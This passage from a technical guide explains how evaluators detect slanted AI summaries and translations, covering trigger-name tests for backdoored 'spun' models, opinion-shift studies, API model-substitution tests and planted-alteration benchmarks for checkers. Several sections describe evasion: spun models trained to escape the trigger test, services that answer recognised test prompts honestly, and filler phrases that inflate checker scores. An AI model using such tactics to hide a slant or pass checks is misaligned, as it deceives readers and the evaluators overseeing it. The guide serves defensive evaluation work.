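The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, known as 80% power. Here, (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05)² is 125.4, so the evaluator needs about 126 pairs.

| Average shift | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 784 |
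| 0.01 | 3,136 |

Halving the slant quadruples the number of pairs, so an adversary who is satisfied with a small effect is much harder to catch.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the evaluator generates five summaries of each of 26 reports, there are 130 pairs, but if a report is hard to summarise fairly, that affects all five of its summaries. If half of the variation in the differences comes from the reports themselves, the 130 pairs provide only about as much information as 43 independent ones. Using more reports is better than summarising the same ones repeatedly.

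### Swapping names in identical texts

A company's summaries may be favourable because its plants are well run. To rule this out, the evaluator can change only the company's name in the source text. If a system mentions the missing retest when the pump report names any of 39 companies but omits it for the 40th, the rest of the report can't explain the omission.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov based their test for spun models on this idea. The evaluator only has to send texts to the model and collect the outputs, without knowing which slant the adversary chose. The test has five steps:

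1. The evaluator lists candidate triggers, such as company names.
2. Software inserts each candidate into every text in a test collection, and the suspect model processes the original and changed versions.
3. Another model converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software measures the distance between the two outputs for each text.
4. The software averages these distances over all the texts to give the candidate's score, x.
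5. The software flags candidates whose scores are unusually high.

The last step uses the median of all the candidates' scores, M, and the median absolute deviation, MAD, which is the median distance between the scores and M. A single extreme score hardly affects either of them. The software flags a candidate if:

(x − M) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose M is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02. A name with a score of 0.40 gets (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (1.4826 × 0.02) = 6.7, far above the threshold. With these values, the test would flag any name with a score above about 0.27.

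Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three spun models whose trigger was "Twitter", using 40 Fortune 500 company names as candidates. The test identified the trigger but also flagged "Facebook", probably because the models represent the two names similarly. An extra flag like this might help an evaluator whose list lacks the real trigger but includes a similar name.

The main weakness is still that the evaluator needs a list of candidates. Testing 40 names on 1,000 articles takes 41,000 outputs, including 1,000 for the original articles, so the evaluator can't try every possible name. A list of names may also miss triggers defined by topic, such as those Das and colleagues studied.

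The distance also doesn't show whether a name makes the outputs kinder, harsher or merely different. A high score means only that the name changes them. For example, a model may have learned facts about a famous company that affect what it writes. If the test flags a name, the evaluator should then measure something specific, such as how often the summaries mention the missing retest. If they mention it 90% of the time for other names and 75% of the time for the suspect name, about 100 summaries in each group would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power.

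An adversary can try to evade the test by training the model to write nearly the same output with and without the trigger, but this weakens the slant. In one setting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, 45.3% of the summaries were positive with the trigger and 41.1% without it, a gap of about 4 points, compared with about 24 in their main experiment. An evaluator who only counted positive summaries would need about 2,200 summaries in each group to detect this gap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov inferred the trade-off from figures like these and don't report running their test on a model trained to evade it.

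### Measuring which way opinions move

If a source scores x and its output scores y, the signed change y − x shows which way the output moved. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* to study language models that write or edit social media posts. A post has many acceptable rewrites, just as a text has many acceptable summaries.

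The researchers tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 contested topics. In separate tasks, the models improved existing posts and drafted new ones from one-sentence arguments. The instructions were to keep the user's voice and meaning. The researchers worded each request three ways, and each model wrote five versions of each text per wording.

To score the opinions, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier compared a text with human-written texts for and against the topic and gave it a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The final score was an average that gave more weight to the more accurate classifiers. The researchers then fitted a regression for each model and topic:

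y − x = average change + effect of the original side + adjustment for the text + adjustment for the request

The two adjustments deal with the lack of independence between rewrites of the same text and between answers to the same request.

When Gemma 3 12B improved existing posts, it shifted opinions significantly on all six topics in that task. It made posts less favourable to atheism and more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The results were similar for the other models and for the drafting task, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift.

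The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to post them. Including them didn't change the overall pattern. The table shows how often two of the models switched sides. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
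|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Gemma's switches on Trump were almost evenly balanced, as careless rewriting or classifier errors might produce, while those on feminism went overwhelmingly one way.

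Some switches of opinion are obvious without a classifier. One sarcastic post about cracking ice carried the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B turned it into an alarmed post about Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction, and added "new research" that the original didn't mention.

Asking a model for its own opinion is a poor substitute for this kind of test. The opinions models expressed directly correlated at only 0.41 with the shifts they introduced. The models tended to express favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but shifted people's posts against it.

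### What a classifier's score can support

The classifiers' accuracy ranged from about 82% for feminism to 93% for cloning. Their scores also measure confidence that a text is on one side, which is different from how strongly its writer holds the opinion. For instance, a post saying Jesus "became a slave to the cross" scored 0.17 on atheism, and a rewrite giving thanks for his sacrifice scored 0.05. Both posts are clearly Christian, and it is hard to argue that the second opposes atheism more strongly.

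If rewrites only make opinions clearer, scores should rise for posts in favour and fall for posts against, so the average would change little. But a classifier that responds more strongly to clear wording on one side could still produce an apparent slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. When they told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the measured shifts moved in the expected directions. They acknowledge that human ratings would be a valuable addition. For now, the study is good evidence of a slant and its direction, but a change of 0.05 in a classifier's score doesn't show how much a reader's impression would change.

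They also modelled what might happen if many people used the same slanted editor. In the model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see from others, some of which the AI has altered. A small bias can build up because people pass on opinions the AI has already shifted. In a simple version, everyone uses the AI and gives 30% of the weight to their original opinion, while the AI keeps 90% of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own. The average opinion eventually moves about 1.9 times as far as a single edit would move it. Simulations on real social networks, with 60% of people using Gemma, produced shifts up to 8.9 times as large. These figures show how a bias could grow, but they aren't evidence that it has, because the opinions were simulated.

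### Tracing a slant to one instruction

The social media platform X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the language model Grok to write short background points about a post. X has published the feature's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run them and test what each guideline did.

They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and asked Grok to explain each one five times. Each explanation had three points, and GPT-5.4 labelled each of the 1,170 points as for abortion, against it or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the points supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it.

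After allowing for repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 percentage points. The interval is wide because the 1,170 data points cover only 78 posts. Grok was also 4 percentage points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one. As in output C, the slant can come entirely from which facts are selected, because a true statement is labeled as support for whichever side it helps.

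The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. The third guideline was for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". Adding it to the other three increased the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in opposition by 5. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. It was the only guideline that significantly increased both gaps.

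This is strong evidence about what caused the slant in this test, because only one instruction changed. It is weaker evidence about the feature as a whole, because the posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, and the judge was another language model. An evaluator can use the same method on any service whose instructions are available. If the operator's summarising service published its instructions, an evaluator could remove them one at a time to look for the one that made the summary omit the missing retest.

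### Tabulating how positions change

Large changes in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. A table comparing the position in each source text with the position in its output shows how often a system changes positions and in which direction. Suppose two systems each summarise 100 inspection reports, and reviewers label every report and summary as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the operator.

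| Summary compared with its report | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable | 10 | 18 |
| The same | 80 | 80 |
| Less favourable | 10 | 2 |

Both systems keep the original position 80% of the time, but only System 2 shows a slant. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as its 18 to 2 would occur only about 4 times in 10,000.

Summarisers have been tested this way before. According to *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, October 2026), a 2024 paper by Liu, Feng and others on a system called P3Sum found that summarisers frequently change the political stance of news articles. *Stance Drift* follows a position through two steps. First, a model receives one of 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and writes a short argument for that position.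 Then, in a separate conversation, the same model reads the argument and chooses which of the five positions it expresses.

The researchers ran this 100 times for every proposition and starting position. They defined the stance preservation rate as the average share of positions that survived. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.2, and perfect preservation would give 1. With the default prompts, none of the nine models exceeded 0.7. The table shows the results for three of them.

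| Starting position | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.962 | 0.857 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.599 | 0.674 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.168 | 0.642 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.903 | 0.515 |
| Average | 0.593 | 0.686 | 0.673 |

GPT-5.4 usually turned moderate positions into strong ones on the same side. These exaggerations made up about four fifths of its errors, and complete reversals less than a twentieth. Because it exaggerated agreement and disagreement about equally, its low score indicates a loss of nuance more than a slant. GPT-4.1 preserved moderate agreement much more often than moderate disagreement. This doesn't show a political slant, because agreement may be the left-wing position on one proposition and the right-wing position on another. An evaluator would have to group the propositions by political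 direction before testing for a political slant.

Asking GPT-5.4 to compare its work with the intended position and revise it raised the rate to 0.613. Wording the request from an impartial reviewer's viewpoint raised it to 0.637, and adding a medium amount of reasoning raised it to 0.775. Nearly a quarter of positions still changed, and adding the reasoning lowered the rate for neutral positions from 0.721 to 0.607. On an older model, GPT-4o-mini, neither examples nor shuffled answer options made much difference.

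These rates mix two kinds of error. The model may write an argument that doesn't match the position, or it may misread an argument that does. To separate them, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". All 20 arguments that were supposed to agree disagreed, so the error came from the writing. GPT-5.4 consistently labelled the arguments for moderate disagreement as strong disagreement, but the majority of the human readers never did, so the error came from the reading.

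The human test covered only one proposition, but the problem it revealed affects anyone who uses an LLM judge to score summaries. A judge that rates mild praise as strong praise can make a faithful summariser appear slanted, so evaluators should first test the judge on texts whose positions people have already labelled.

### Comparing a system with a trusted one

The methods described so far require the evaluator to choose a name, topic or scale. Another approach, called a two-sample test, is to give a suspect system and a trusted one the same prompts and test whether their outputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops such a test for checking whether a company that offers access to a model is running the version it advertises.

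Their test compares every output with every other output for the same prompt. The similarity of two outputs is based on how many positions hold the same character or token (a word or part of a word). If the systems are the same, outputs from different systems should be about as similar as outputs from the same system. The test statistic is:

difference = average similarity within the trusted outputs + average similarity within the suspect outputs − 2 × average similarity between them

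If the average similarity is 0.50 within each set of outputs and 0.44 between the two sets, the difference is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.12. To test whether this is more than chance, software can shuffle the outputs between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting models that were compressed to save computing or given a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. These differences don't necessarily imply bad intentions, because compression, watermarks and mistakes in the settings can all change a model's outputs.

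When used to look for slant, this test can flag a system that merely prefers different synonyms, and it will miss a spun model if none of the prompts contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues point out that the choice of similarity measure determines what the test can detect, so an evaluator can compare something that matters to the reader, such as whether a summary mentions the missing retest. Suppose 70 of 100 summaries from the trusted system mention it, compared with 50 of 100 from the suspect system. If the two systems were the same, a gap this large would occur about 0.4% of the time.

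The trusted system must also run under realistic conditions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest companies use different settings for randomness and repetition and may add their own system prompts. When the researchers adjusted a version of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate this variation, it had no power to detect a service that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. The same happened with a rank-based test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this test also needs access to the trusted model's probabilities.

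The method in *API-TAIL* first adjusts for changes that affect all the outputs, then counts the outputs that are still unusual for the advertised model. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type, while flagging honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. It may be less useful for detecting slant, because a slanted system prompt affects every output and the adjustment could remove some of the evidence. A fluent summary that leaves out the retest may also not be unusual for the model.

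### False alarms from running many tests

If the tests are independent, an evaluator who tests 40 company names at the 5% level has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one false alarm on a system with no slant. The name-swapping test can also produce false alarms. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe their threshold of 2.24 as a 97.5% probability that a candidate is an outlier, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 1 ordinary name in 80 will exceed it. With 40 names, roughly 40% of models with no slant would have at least one name flagged.

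The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 40 names, the threshold for each test is 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.125%. To detect the shift of 0.05 with 80% power, the evaluator needs about 265 pairs per name instead of 126. Holm's method, which API-TAIL uses, is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result, 0.05 ÷ 39 to the next, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails.

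When an evaluator only needs to know whether a system is slanted at all, combining the results of many tests into one can be more efficient. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for services that may be substituting one model for another, using a method suited to cases where only a few prompts reveal the difference. The paper also warns that a dishonest service may recognise test prompts and answer those honestly. Test reports should therefore look like the ones customers normally send.

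Another option is to use the first round of tests only to choose what to test again. If one company name out of 40 stands out, the evaluator can collect 126 new pairs for that name and test it once at the 5% level. The new reports must be different from the first ones, because a chance feature of those texts may have made the name stand out.

### Why a measured slant does not show intent

A slant that passes these checks can still have an innocent cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families shifted opinions in largely similar ways, and they suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason. That is more plausible than five developers coordinating a slant against atheism. A summariser could also learn to praise the pump plant's operator because the web contains many of the company's press releases.

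Finding the cause of a slant doesn't settle the question either. X chose the guideline that caused Grok's slant, but the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and the test can't show whether anyone at X expected or wanted the effect.

A slant that appears for one company but not for similar ones suggests manipulation more strongly than a general tendency towards optimism does, especially if that company runs the service. The evidence is stronger still if the slant disappears when the same model runs without the service's instructions. To establish intent, an evaluator would still need evidence from outside the outputs, such as an instruction to leave out failed inspections or a record of who added slanted examples to the training data.

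## Testing the checks with planted alterations

Before relying on a checking procedure, an evaluator needs to know how many alterations it would miss. They can't measure this on ordinary outputs, because manipulations are presumably rare and nobody knows which outputs contain them. So they plant alterations, as in the test for human reviewers, and count how many the procedure catches.

The planted alterations should differ from faithful text only in meaning. If altering 50 good summaries also makes them clumsy, a checker can score well by detecting clumsiness.

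### Making matched pairs

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, set out a protocol that avoids this problem:

1. An annotator reads a source and a summary of it, and discards the summary if it is badly written or contains a factual error.
2. A language model makes about 30 different small edits to the summary, some of which change its meaning.
3. The same annotator labels each edited summary as consistent with the source, inconsistent or borderline. The test leaves out the borderline ones.

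One summary reported that European Commission employees were "forced to delete" TikTok from their work devices. The annotator accepted an edit to "instructed to remove" and rejected one to "not required to delete". Accepted and rejected edits both inserted an average of 3.6 words and deleted about as many, so a checker couldn't tell them apart by size.

The method is cheap because an annotator who knows the source can judge a small edit quickly. Laban and colleagues made 6,348 edited summaries of ten kinds of text, such as news, US bills and sales calls. Each kind cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 for annotating ordinary summaries. Annotators also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, or 0.82 when borderline cases were included.

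An evaluator looking for slant should keep borderline cases as a separate group, because a careful manipulator would aim for them. The labels also need to suit the reader, because "instructed" is weaker than "forced" and the difference could matter to someone checking obligations.

For the pump report, the verified summary might be "Two of nine pumps at the plant failed. The operator says both were replaced; the inspector has not retested them." The table shows possible pairs of edits.

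| What changes | Altered version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "the inspector has retested them" | "the inspector has yet to retest them" |
| Attribution | "Both were replaced" | "According to the operator, both were replaced" |
| Number | "Three of nine pumps" | "Two of the nine pumps" |
| Certainty | "the inspector may not have retested them" | "the inspector hasn't retested them" |
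| Omission | The summary loses its last clause | The summary loses "at the plant" |

The last row goes beyond SummEdits, which tests only whether a summary's statements are consistent with the source. Without that row, the test couldn't show whether a procedure would catch output C. The test also needs a harmless deletion, because otherwise a checker could succeed by flagging every short summary.

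Each altered version should contain only one change, because a manipulator may need only one and multiple changes can be easier to detect. In SummEdits, the models' average score rose from 59% to 74% as the number of edit types in a summary rose from one to four.

A person should also confirm that each planted alteration changes the meaning. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite factual claims and check its own rewrites. Human annotators agreed with the resulting label for 23 of 24 claims that were supposed to keep their truth value, but for only 13 of 33 that were supposed to reverse it. A test using the unverified labels would have marked some correct answers as wrong.

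An evaluator can also check whether a test is too easy by training a simple classifier on surface features of the planted pairs, such as word overlap. If the classifier can separate the altered versions from the harmless ones, the pairs contain clues that a real manipulation might not. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a similar classifier to predict human labels. All six checkers they tested did worse on summaries that this classifier got confidently wrong.

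### Measuring the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

Most checkers return a score, so the hit rate depends on the threshold. To compare checkers fairly, the evaluator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, then sets each checker's threshold to produce that many.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 harmless versions and 200 altered ones, and can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%. They set the threshold so that the checker flags 10 of the harmless versions. If the checker then flags 120 of the altered ones, its hit rate is 60%. The evaluator should set the threshold on one group of sources and measure both rates on another, because the rates will look better on the texts used to set the threshold than on new ones.

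If a checker flags none of n faithful summaries, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 faithful summaries with none flagged. Some of these summaries should be unedited, because Oksanen's trained checker flagged harmless edits about four times as often as unedited text.

The results in *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) show that a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between checkers. The researchers made SummEdits harder by having a language model name one phrase in a summary and supply a replacement, leaving the rest unchanged. They then removed swaps of a word for its opposite and simple changes to dates and numbers. The test has 2,121 altered summaries and 2,120 faithful ones. Models had to flag the altered summaries and explain what was wrong.

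The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the other two rates because the two groups are almost equal in size. The last column counts an altered summary only when a model flags it and explains the error at least partly correctly.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged and explained, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 54% | 6% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 73% | 26% | 0.46 |
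| Claude 3 Opus | 71% | 67% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 87% | 80% | 0.27 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4o produces about four times as many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest hit rate of the models tested because it flags almost everything.

Some of the correct flags were lucky. Among 350 explanations that human annotators judged wrong or only partly right, 45% pointed to an unrelated part of the summary. A reviewer who received such a flag might check the wrong sentence, find no error and pass the summary.

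When SummEdits appeared in 2023, the best model, GPT-4, had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 90.9% for people. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 71% on US bills to 88% on company earnings calls. Newer models probably do better on both tests, but part of any improvement could come from having seen the published examples in training. Evaluators can avoid this, and measure accuracy on the kind of text they work with, by making private pairs from their own documents.

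Another type of test plants errors at several levels of severity. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took correct answers to 100 questions and made five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of false details. They then measured the correlation between each checker's scores and the severity of the errors, where −1 is a perfect result. The correlation was −0.74 when Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers directly, and −0.83 when it only split them into claims for an entailment model to check.

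This favours splitting when comparing systems that make different numbers of errors. It doesn't show that splitting is better at catching a single falsehood, which barely lowers the share of supported claims. The mildest level matters most for that purpose.

### Challenge sets for translation

Tests of translation metrics also use pairs. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) collects examples of 68 kinds of difficulty, mostly accuracy errors, ranging from changed characters to mistakes that require real-world knowledge to detect. WMT used the collection in 2022 and 2023. The follow-up paper, *ACES* (2023), explains that such challenge sets measure how well a metric distinguishes a good translation of a source text from an incorrect one.

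For the pump report, the good German translation might say that the operator "darf" (may) run the new pumps, while the incorrect one might say that he "muss" (must). The metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score.

Passing such a test is necessary but doesn't establish a useful hit rate. Suppose a metric gives these scores:

| Sentence | Good translation | Altered translation |
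|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The check ranks the good translation above the altered one in both pairs. But an evaluator usually has only one translation of each sentence, so the check needs a score threshold, and any threshold that flags both altered translations also flags the good translation of sentence 2. The evaluator should therefore pool the scores from all the pairs and measure the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, as with summaries.

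Amrhein and colleagues recommend combining metrics with different strengths and giving more weight to the source than to overlap with a reference translation. The second recommendation is especially relevant to manipulation, because the pump translation still had a BLEU score of 89 without the word "not".

### Failures in both directions

A checker can fail by missing harmful changes or by reacting to harmless ones. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. All seven types of edit, including paraphrasing, simplifying and replacing words with synonyms, were meant to keep the summaries faithful, so a good checker's scores should hardly have changed.

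All six checkers reacted to some of the edits. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing or shortening. MiniCheck was steadier but had trouble with equivalent negations, such as "did not pass" for "failed". Ramprasad and Wallace found the same weakness in MiniCheck on shorter texts.

The scores also depended on how much source text AlignScore used in each comparison. The unedited legal summaries averaged 0.36 when AlignScore compared each summary sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when it included the two neighbouring source sentences on each side. An evaluator who changes this setting has to choose the threshold again.

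Mujahid and colleagues checked with an entailment model that their edits were harmless, but no human annotators confirmed this, so some drops in score may be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace found that several checkers' scores changed more after GPT-4 reworded a summary than after a person fixed its factual error. Harmful edits are less likely to explain that result.

Dhole and colleagues tested the opposite failure with 200 hand-checked claims. Each model had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the share of correct answers for three models without special training.

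| Change to the claim | Effect on the correct answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a related event | None | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Adds a source, such as "according to industry insiders" | None | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Adds "not" | Reverses it | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Adds a weaker negative, such as "hardly" | Reverses it | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Adds doubt | Reverses it | 50% | 60% | 45% |

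The models did fairly well with added detail and much less well with negation and doubt. Each figure covers at most 20 claims, so GPT-4o's true rate, measured at 50%, could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Some labels are also open to dispute. One claim in the last group says that the general public doubts a screenwriter's date of birth, and the evidence is unlikely to mention such doubts. In the second group, adding industry insiders to a claim doesn't change the correct answer, even though the evidence may not mention them. Anyone checking a summary would want to flag that addition, so a high score in that row may partly reflect leniency.

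Adding altered claims to the ordinary training data raised GPT-4o-mini's average across the types of change from 78% to 85%. However, the test used the same types of alteration as the training, and Oksanen's checker failed mostly on changes unlike those it had learned. An evaluator who trains a checker this way should keep some types of alteration out of the training data and report the results for those types separately.

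### When the writer knows the checker

A hit rate measured on planted alterations applies to real ones only if the two are similar. They may not be, because someone who can run the checker privately can choose alterations that it misses.

Suppose a checker catches 80% of planted alterations. The plant's operator could write several misleading summaries and test each one before publishing, without understanding how the checker works. If each summary has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67% with five attempts (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% with ten.

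Knowing something about a checker makes it easier to fool. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for wording that was common in high-scoring summaries and tried phrases that add no facts, including a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document. Adding these phrases raised the scores from SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a similar checker, UniEval, by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real factual error. In one example, which they picked because it was striking, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

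The scores of an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini barely moved, but the judge sometimes relied on its own knowledge. When the source contained false information, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases. It made comparable errors in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate. Added text can also mislead LLM judges. Dhole and colleagues cite research by Raina and others on "universal" attacks against these judges, which work on many different inputs.

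For translation, an adversary could tune a system to a known metric, as some developers at WMT25 may have done for honest reasons.

Several precautions make gaming harder:

- The evaluator doesn't disclose which checkers or thresholds they use, and changes them from time to time.
- Software removes sentences that make no claim about the subject before it calculates a score.
- The checker scores each sentence separately and reports the lowest score, so an added sentence can't raise the result.
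- Anyone who submits outputs receives a decision without a score, and only a limited number of attempts.

Ordinary planted alterations don't replace a test against a capable opponent. For that test, the evaluator can give a colleague access to the checker and ask them to write alterations that pass it. The detection rate for these alterations should be reported separately from the rate for ordinary ones. It is the better guide when the writer of a summary or translation has something to gain from altering the meaning.

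### How little two good checkers overlap

Using more than one checker seems an obvious defence. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared the claims flagged by GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which had similar average balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact (76.2% and 77.4%). The overlap is the number of claims both models flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. For example, if each checker flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60 ÷ 140, or 43%.

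The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 collections and below 65% on 9. It was lower where unsupported claims were rare. An evaluator who studied the flags from only one of these checkers could therefore be misled about which errors a system makes.

The estimated number of errors can be misleading too. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated how often summarisers made unsupported claims, by up to 13 percentage points, while two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it, although all three had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%. On a different collection, choosing MiniCheck's threshold to match the error rate in some human-labelled examples made its estimates for other systems more accurate, whereas choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made them less accurate.

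A small overlap between two checkers' flags suggests that combining them could help, but doesn't prove it. The checkers might catch different errors, or they might catch the same errors and raise different false alarms. Planted alterations can show which is happening, because the evaluator knows which flags are right.

Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers share weaknesses. The checkers detected unsupported summary claims only about half the time when the claims copied most of their wording from the source. A sentence copied from the pump report with "not" deleted is one such claim. Because the checkers share this weakness, combining them would probably help least with these alterations, which are the easiest to make.

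### Ten altered summaries in 10,000

Even a good checker can produce mostly false flags when alterations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 summaries are altered. A checker with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 8 of the altered summaries and about 500 of the 9,990 faithful ones. The table compares this checker with a stricter one and with two ways of combining two such checkers, assuming the two make errors independently.

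| Procedure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| One stricter checker | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Flag if either of two checkers does | 96% | 9.75% | 9.6 | 974 | 1% |
| Flag only if both do | 64% | 0.25% | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |

The first checker has a much higher balanced accuracy (87.5%) than the stricter one (75%). But if a person needs five minutes to review each flag, reviewing all the flags would take about 42 hours for the first checker and about 75 minutes for the stricter one. Someone with one afternoon would find more alterations with the stricter checker.

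The evaluator can also raise the base rate by choosing which summaries to check. If all 10 altered summaries are among the 200 that concern the operator's plants, running the first checker on only those 200 gives the same 8 true flags with about 10 false ones. This approach requires a good guess about who would benefit from an alteration, and it will miss manipulation on any other subject.

### From a cheap check to human review

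An evaluator who can't narrow the search this way can check in stages instead, which can still give a high hit rate with a manageable number of reviews. A cheap checker reads everything, a stronger and more expensive one reads what the first flags, and people read what the second also flags. The table shows the results for the same 10,000 summaries over three stages, again assuming independent errors.

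| Stage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Altered summaries still flagged | Faithful summaries still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 95% | 15% | 9.5 | 1,499 |
| Stronger check | 90% | 1% | 8.6 | 15 |
| Human review | 90% | 5% | 7.7 | 1 |

People read only about 24 summaries and find 77% of the alterations. The first check's threshold should allow false alarms, because any altered summary it misses never reaches the later stages. Its 15% false-alarm rate would be unacceptable if people had to review every flag, but here it adds only about 1,500 runs of the stronger check.

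Shared errors weaken this procedure because the stronger check may repeat the weaker one's false alarms. All the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested tended to reject supported claims that were heavily reworded. If the stronger check wrongly flags 20% of the faithful summaries it receives instead of 1%, reviewers will have to read about 300 faithful summaries instead of 15.

Adding another first-pass check, and passing on whatever either one flags, should catch more alterations unless both checks miss the same ones. In that case, the extra check adds only false alarms. SummExecEdit suggests that this is a real danger, since every model it tested missed the same 60 altered summaries. If the models' misses had been independent, the expected number of summaries missed by all of them would have been far below one. Thorat and colleagues read the 60 and found mostly subtle shifts of meaning, wrong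 inferences and unsupported details.

Checks that work in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes than several language models with similar prompts. For the pump summaries, a program could compare numbers, another check could look for each point on the key-content list, and an LLM judge could test each claim against the source.

The evaluator should then test the whole sequence by mixing summaries with planted alterations into the incoming ones, and removing the planted summaries before anyone relies on them. Checking a random sample of 200 unflagged summaries is a poor substitute, because alterations are so rare here that the sample would almost certainly contain none. If 38 of 50 planted alterations are still flagged after human review, the overall hit rate is 76%, with a plausible range of 62% to 87%. A result well below the 77% predicted from the separate stages would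 mean that the rates measured for those stages don't hold in practice, perhaps because reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop reading carefully.
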